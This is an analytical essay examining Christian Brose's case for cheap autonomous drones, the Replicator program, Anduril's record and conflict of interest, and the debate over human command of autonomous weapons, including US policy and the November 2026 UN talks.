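By the August 2025 deadline, the program had apparently fielded hundreds of systems. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T. S. Allen, who had directed the work at DIU, said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones" by the time he left that summer and suggested that thousands more were on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also attributes its figure of "only hundreds" to a former official. This evidence is thin, but the Pentagon has published nothing better, and the exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hicks and Sherman write that the program was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025, but that they can't say whether it met its goal.

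Late budgets probably contributed. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The defense analyst Bill Greenwalt had warned Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could rarely move as fast as Replicator required. The results fit Brose's diagnosis, but they are much weaker evidence about his remedy, since Replicator had neither the money nor the independence he had called for.

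In December 2023, after Politico quoted anonymous executives who called the Replicator program disorganized, Brose publicly defended it on LinkedIn, telling them, with an obscenity, to help or keep quiet. The Pentagon has since confirmed that it chose two Anduril drones for the program, the Altius-600 and the Ghost-X.

### Bigger orders and robotic fighters

Congress provided much more money in a July 2025 budget law. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the law put $4 billion to $8 billion into the kinds of systems Replicator had bought, and it doubled DIU's flexible funding to $2 billion.

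The Pentagon has also begun holding contests somewhat like the ones Brose suggested. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second round. And it has put unmanned systems under a manager who reports directly to its leaders, much as Brose proposed for his alternative buying offices.

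In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that this manager's office had delivered more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East that year, for about $782 million. But more than 24,000 of them were defenses against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest included over 1,300 attack drones and more than 100 robotic boats and submarines. The office still probably delivered more attack drones in one year than Replicator did in nearly two, but they went to the Middle East rather than the Pacific.

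The largest success so far is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a robotic jet that flies with crewed fighters. The Air Force's leader previewed plans for 1,000 to 2,000 of them in March 2023. On June 17, 2026, the service gave Anduril and General Atomics production contracts for at least 150 by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The service wants 500 by 2032. Aviation Week lists Boeing and Lockheed Martin among the companies the Air Force originally considered.

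Brose can take some credit for the approach, since the Air Force picked two winners and kept them competing. But a military service ran the program and took it from a public plan to production in a little over three years. Existing institutions can evidently move quickly when their leaders insist, which weakens his case for going around them.

The jets are also not very cheap. The Air Force originally expected to pay about $30 million each, a third of the price of an F-35, and officials say the actual cost is lower. Suppose an enemy missile costs $2 million and hits half the time. The enemy would then spend an average of $4 million to destroy a $30 million jet, so the jet would badly fail Brose's cost condition. It could still be worth buying if it survived many missions or took a missile meant for a crewed fighter.

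### Anduril's record

Palmer Luckey founded Anduril in 2017, and investors valued it at $30.5 billion in June 2025, according to dev.ua. Its main software, Lattice, combines data from many sensors and helps machines navigate and work together. Brose told Congress that the software also makes hardware cheaper. A traditional air defense unit has few trained operators, so it needs a few expensive long-range radars. If software does most of the monitoring, the unit can spread many cheaper sensors over the same area.

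Anduril often develops products with its own money before it has a buyer. In 2024 Brose said the company would invest hundreds of millions of dollars in a factory designed to make tens of thousands of vehicles and weapons a year. By June 2026 Anduril had opened the five-million-square-foot plant near Columbus, Ohio, Stassis reported.

The company has also had embarrassing failures. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) and a Reuters investigation described several of them:

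- More than a dozen robotic boats running Lattice failed to follow instructions and shut down during a Navy exercise off California in May 2025. Sailors warned of a possible threat to life.
- A mechanical problem damaged the engine of Anduril's robotic fighter before a planned flight test.
- A test of a counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.
- Two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests.

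An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that failure is an intentional part of testing. That is a reasonable defense of a crashed prototype, since a company whose tests never fail is probably testing too cautiously, but it is weaker for the boats, which shared software and failed together.

The reports from Ukraine are more worrying. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, Ukrainian users found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets. They also found that the Ghost drone struggled against Russian jamming, and jamming is one of the first things China would try.

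Suppliers that depend on venture capital bring other risks. Clark pointed out that their investors are used to getting back ten or twenty times their money. Brose replied that defense companies will have to accept less, though more than the 2 or 3 percent he says traditional contractors earn. Investors who won't accept less may push a company to raise prices once the military depends on it, or may stop funding it during a war. A company can also bid too low on a fixed-price contract and need a rescue. If the military can operate its drones only through one company's software, that company will become another prime contractor.

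Brose told Clark that the Pentagon is right to complain about proprietary "black boxes," and that the government should define the interfaces that connect different companies' products. The Air Force has done roughly this with its robotic fighters. It owns the basic software architecture and has awarded software contracts to six companies, including Anduril (*The Aviationist's U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, 2026).

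### Brose's financial interest

Brose has a conflict of interest. He is president of a company that makes money when the government follows his advice, and he has given that advice to Congress on the company's behalf.

His main military argument slightly predates his job at Anduril, but he published the detailed buying plan after joining, and it closely matches the company's business. The government would buy finished products at fixed prices, let efficient companies keep larger profits, and reward those that had spent their own money on development. The plan was not entirely new or self-serving, since McNamara's Pentagon also moved toward fixed-price contracts, according to Ignatius, and Harris's radio shows that private development can work.

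Brose answers the suspicion that he wants to replace his competitors' products with his own by saying that the government should keep buying exquisite weapons too. He still has a conflict of interest, because Anduril would benefit from a larger budget that pays for both kinds of weapon. Hicks, who was running much of the Pentagon and did not sell drones, also concluded that the military needed thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Her agreement is better evidence for buying them than Brose's testimony, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon should buy them from Anduril.

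## Can people stay in command of weapons that machines control?

Brose thinks officers can command armed machines much as they have always commanded soldiers, by setting limits in advance and delegating only the tasks a subordinate has shown it can do. He is most convincing about war at sea and in the air, where civilians are fewer and targets are easier to recognize. But no court can punish a machine for a mistake, and thousands of machines can make the same mistake at once. US policy is fairly close to Brose's position. About 100 countries want binding international rules on autonomous weapons but failed to get them in November 2026.

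### Autonomy as delegation

Brose credits the idea of "human command, machine control" to Bryan Clark and Dan Patt, a former official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Brose told Clark that he dislikes the Pentagon's usual term, "manned/unmanned teaming," because it suggests that person and machine are equals.

Brose defines autonomy unusually, saying it "describes the relationship between a human who is delegating tasks" and whoever or whatever carries them out. Armies have always worked by delegation. A superior sets clear limits, trains and tests subordinates, and comes to trust them with the tasks they do reliably. He thinks militaries can treat machines the same way, so the law and procedures that already govern command can govern machines too. He expects machines to take over repetitive technical work, and notes that tens of thousands of people in the US military process what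 its sensors collect.

To see how one person might command many machines, imagine a commander ordered to stop landing craft from reaching a beach. She gives 60 armed drones a stretch of water to patrol, a list of ship types they may attack, and a four-hour limit. Software chooses which drones search and which strike, and fills the gap when the enemy shoots one down. The commander watches for trouble and can call the drones back.

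How closely a commander can supervise 60 drones depends on how fast they find targets. If each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, together they find one every ten seconds. If she needs a minute to check each target, she can check only one in six. With five assistants, they could check every target, and six people is still a small crew for 60 drones. But if the landing craft arrive all at once and the rate rises tenfold, even six people can check only a tenth of the targets. Critics made a similar point at a Washington hearing in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

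A commander who checks no individual target still decides where the drones may attack, what they may attack, and for how long. In the same way, an officer who lays a naval minefield decides where the mines go but not which ship will hit one. The commander controls the outcome only as far as she can predict what the drones will meet. She can predict that fairly well in open water full of warships, but much less well if a ferry carrying refugees might cross the area.

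She may also be unable to call the drones back if the enemy jams their communications, so their orders must already cover whatever might happen while they are out of contact.

The philosopher Kate Devitt has proposed a way to hold commanders responsible for such orders. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), she compares the orders to advance care directives, in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before the machines set out, when there was still time to deliberate, and would be accountable for what they did under it. This deals well with the speed of combat, but less well with situations the commander did not foresee. A commander's bad directive may kill strangers, whereas a patient's mostly harms the patient. The directive would have to tell the machines to hold their fire in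 any unforeseen situation, and recognizing such a situation may be the hardest task for a machine.

### How far machines resemble soldiers

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorized his men to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls telling his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his.

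A machine cannot take responsibility in that way. International law can hold a commander guilty of war crimes committed by her troops if she knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine can't commit a crime, so only the conduct of the people involved counts. A commander who sends out drones that she knows cannot tell an ambulance from an army truck may be guilty. If the drones passed every test but still hit an ambulance, probably nobody is guilty.

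Brose could reply that the same is true when a guided missile malfunctions. The law does not require a culprit for every accident, and the state that fired the missile may still owe compensation. That reply is reasonable, but to make it Brose would have to give up the comparison with a human subordinate. A soldier who chooses to fire on an ambulance can go to prison, and the threat of prison is one reason officers can trust soldiers with weapons.

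Machines also fail differently from soldiers, because machines that run the same software share its flaws. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a certain kind of bus for a troop carrier, about ten of them will make the mistake. If 1,000 drones run the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that it contains this flaw, the average number of mistakes is still ten, but either no drone makes the mistake or all 1,000 do. An enemy who discovers the flaw can also trigger the mistake. But engineers who find the flaw first can correct every drone at once, which is much faster than retraining 1,000 soldiers.

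Brose's comparison therefore works as advice to commanders, who should give machines clear limits and trust them gradually. It doesn't show that existing law and practice are enough, because both depend on subordinates who fear punishment and rarely all make the same mistake.

### Better than a frightened 19-year-old

Brose does not expect machines to be perfect, but in his 2019 essay, which Majalla reprinted, he predicts that they will probably become better at telling tanks from other vehicles than "a scared 19-year-old is." If so, a military that insists on perfect machines may kill more civilians, because it will leave the decision to exhausted and frightened people.

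"Better" is hard to define here. Suppose soldiers see 100 civilian vehicles and wrongly attack 5 percent of them. Drones wrongly attack only 1 percent, but they search a far larger area and see 10,000. The drones would wrongly attack 100 civilian vehicles, compared with five for the soldiers. They would presumably also destroy many more enemy vehicles, and they might replace artillery that would have killed more bystanders. A fair test would compare the civilian harm each method causes in achieving the same military result. In the essay, Brose compares only the accuracy of single decisions.

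Ramos's argument against autonomous killing directly challenges this standard, though it is not aimed at Brose in particular. He made the kind of mistake that Brose hopes machines would prevent, yet he still thinks it would be wrong to hand them the decision. He accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in what his sensors and soldiers reported. But he objects that close combat requires people to judge intentions. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he does not believe that more data or computing power will enable a machine to tell which.

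Brose and Ramos disagree less than it first appears. Brose's example is recognizing a tank, and Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. A war over Taiwan would begin largely in those places. But if Chinese troops got ashore, the fighting would move into towns, and drones that had done well against ships would face the problems Ramos describes. Ramos predicts that machines will never be able to judge intentions. The recent progress of AI is a reason to doubt this, but a commander still needs evidence about the machine she has now.

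### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Brose relies on testing to supply that evidence. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its makers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. These figures hold only if battles resemble the tests, and the enemy will try to make them differ by using new decoys, painting its vehicles in strange patterns and jamming some sensors but not others until it finds something that works.

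People fall for tricks too, but soldiers often notice that something is wrong and warn each other. Software may keep making the same mistake until an engineer changes it. Each change also makes earlier test results less reliable, since fixing one fault can cause another. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, an article about how militaries review new weapons, treat it as a familiar point that battlefield technology outpaces the armed forces. Brose's preference for short-lived machines and constant software updates would help American forces respond to the enemy's tricks but would also leave testers less time to check each version.

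Militaries can reduce the risk by having skilled teams attack their own systems, recording every failure in the field, and retesting after each update. Brose's analogy with training is useful here, because armies keep training soldiers after they pass a test. But this work takes money and staff, so the autonomous force costs more than its drones alone.

### More time for ethics, and limits on the map

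Brose argues in the essay that autonomy could enable "more humans to pay more attention to the ethics of war than ever before." Machines would process data and assign tasks, leaving people free to think about what the war should achieve and what it should not destroy.

This could happen, but the military might simply employ fewer people. If the Pentagon replaces 100 analysts with one commander and dismisses the analysts, fewer people will be thinking about ethics. The claim would be more believable if the military kept some analysts to study where civilians are and investigate mistakes. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm, and the answer is a good test of Brose's claim.

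Brose also suggests borrowing the concept of "areas of active hostilities," places where the US government applies a lower threshold for using force. He calls it a legal concept, though it comes from American counterterrorism policy, not the international law of war. Under such a rule, machines could choose targets on their own in a marked area of sea but would need a person's approval everywhere else.

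This is one of his most practical proposals, and many supporters of arms control also want limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. It would work best in remote waters that civilian ships can avoid. But the Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route, and China has a maritime militia that uses fishing boats, so a drone confined to a set area there would still need a way to tell whether a boat was just fishing.

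### Meaningful human control

Many arms-control advocates want *meaningful human control* over individual attacks, which would require a person to understand the target and its surroundings, have time to think, and be able to stop the attack. Approving whatever a computer recommends would not qualify. In 2003 American Patriot air-defense crews in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after their equipment misidentified the aircraft as missiles. People supervised both launches, but they had little time and depended on what the system showed them.

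The two standards differ most clearly when a drone loses contact with its commander and then finds a landing craft. Under "human command, machine control", the drone may attack if the landing craft fits its orders, while a strict version of "meaningful human control" requires it to hold its fire until a person can judge that particular attack. Holding fire would protect the ferry full of refugees, but it would also let China disarm an American drone force simply by jamming its communications.

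Brose has a strong case when the target is a warship or an incoming missile. Navies already use automatic guns against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to respond. The case for meaningful human control is stronger when the targets are people, because the machine has to judge what they are doing, and a mistake is more likely to kill someone who has no part in the war. In the essay, Brose says the debate should not become a choice between human and machine control. A sensible way to follow this advice would be to set different rules for different targets, but he has not done so in any detail.

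### Escalation and arms races

Arms-control advocates and AI-safety researchers also worry about what happens when both sides have autonomous weapons. They object to such weapons in general, including those in Brose's plan.

One fear is that fast machines will start or widen a war that nobody chose. Suppose American and Chinese drones are patrolling near each other, and both are programmed to return fire. A faulty sensor on one drone wrongly detects a shot. The drone fires, the others respond, and within a minute dozens of machines are fighting while the commanders are still asking what happened. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, though this game has the same limits as the war games that Brose cites.

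Commanders could prevent this by requiring human approval for the first shot, and Brose's framework allows for such a rule. But his central claim, that the faster kill chain wins, gives each side in a crisis a reason to drop the rule before the other does. But uncrewed machines can also make a crisis less likely to escalate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

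The same pressure can lead two countries to skip tests they would otherwise have done, because each fears that the other will deploy first. Both then end up with less reliable weapons and no lasting lead. Brose wrote in 2019 that the greater danger was Americans moving too slowly and being too reluctant to trust machines. He may be right about a particular delay, but his argument includes no point at which the military should stop speeding up.

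Leaders may also find it easier to go to war if none of their soldiers will die. Brose rightly counts the lives saved as a benefit. The danger is smaller in the case of Taiwan, because China would have to send large numbers of troops to occupy the island. It is greater for small strikes against weak countries, where a government could use drones for months without much political damage.

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz object to autonomous killing itself. They argue that some of the worst killing in history was systematic and unemotional, and that autonomous weapons encourage people to see their targets as less than human. They are responding to supporters of these weapons, who often say that machines will kill without anger or panic. Brose's point about the frightened teenager still has force, since fear and rage do cause massacres. But soldiers sometimes refuse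 to take part in a massacre, and a machine with no rule against the order would carry it out.

### Whether restraint would bind China

Brose mainly answers calls for restraint by arguing that China and Russia have fewer ethical concerns, so American restraint would give them an advantage. He told Clark that a government founded on distrust of its own people would be more willing to delegate decisions about weapons to machines.

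He offered this as an impression, and it could be wrong. Later in the same conversation he agreed with Clark that American forces are better able to act on their own initiative, because China's military is run from the top and distrusts its lower ranks. A government like that might prefer machines because they never disobey, or it might refuse to let them act without permission. At UN talks in 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would have affected few real weapons. One criterion was that nobody could shut the weapon off once it had started.

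Even if Brose is right about China, his reply is an argument against restraint by the United States alone, whereas a treaty would bind both countries. The best objection to a treaty is that nobody could check whether a country was obeying it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update may be enough to let a drone attack without a person's approval. Rules about behavior that others can see, such as keeping armed drones a certain distance from another country's ships, would be easier to enforce.

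### What US policy requires

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also calls for rigorous testing of hardware and software under realistic conditions. The directive is close to Brose's position, because a commander could exercise judgment by setting a weapon's limits without approving each attack.

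The word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, describes three different policy formulas among Australia's military partners, all based on the same law. People cannot even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. It also required yearly reviews to keep up with advances in AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." In his letter, Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could cause American weapons to hit American troops, allies or civilians. He added that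 an enemy might provoke such an accident so that the host country would restrict or close American bases. Brose should take this risk seriously because his strategy needs bases in Asia, and losing access to Okinawa after one such accident could do more damage than a year's delay in buying drones.

Congress has considered putting some of the safeguards into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose staff Brose once ran, finished a draft defense bill that endorses autonomous weapons but would regulate them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that:

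- operators can supervise a system, intervene and shut it down;
- the system keeps records of how it selected its targets;
- testers try it against adversaries who adapt;
- the Pentagon collects reports of failures and near misses;
- no AI system makes the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules would turn Brose's general appeal to testing and command into specific duties. Records of target selection would help investigators identify who was responsible for a bad attack. But the office that would oversee the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published while the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote, pointed out that the draft doesn't explain what human judgment would look like in practice.

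The committee also wanted a new command for robotics and autonomous systems to handle training and doctrine. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. If it takes on training and doctrine, its officers may have more influence than any directive on how closely one person has to watch 60 drones.

### The UN talks in November 2026

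Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. They wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian.

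About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement. On November 21, after an all-night session, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the campaign group Stop Killer Robots calling it a "watered-down mandate."

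While the United States opposes binding limits, it can't find out whether its rivals would accept them, which makes Brose's argument about China harder to test. Russia's resistance does support his doubts, since Farge reports that it weakened even the compromise.

Some observers and former military officials now want countries to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single government could block a treaty. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s, and most countries joined the treaty, although the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage smaller countries from buying them and make using them more shameful, but it would not bind the countries most likely to fight over Taiwan unless they joined.
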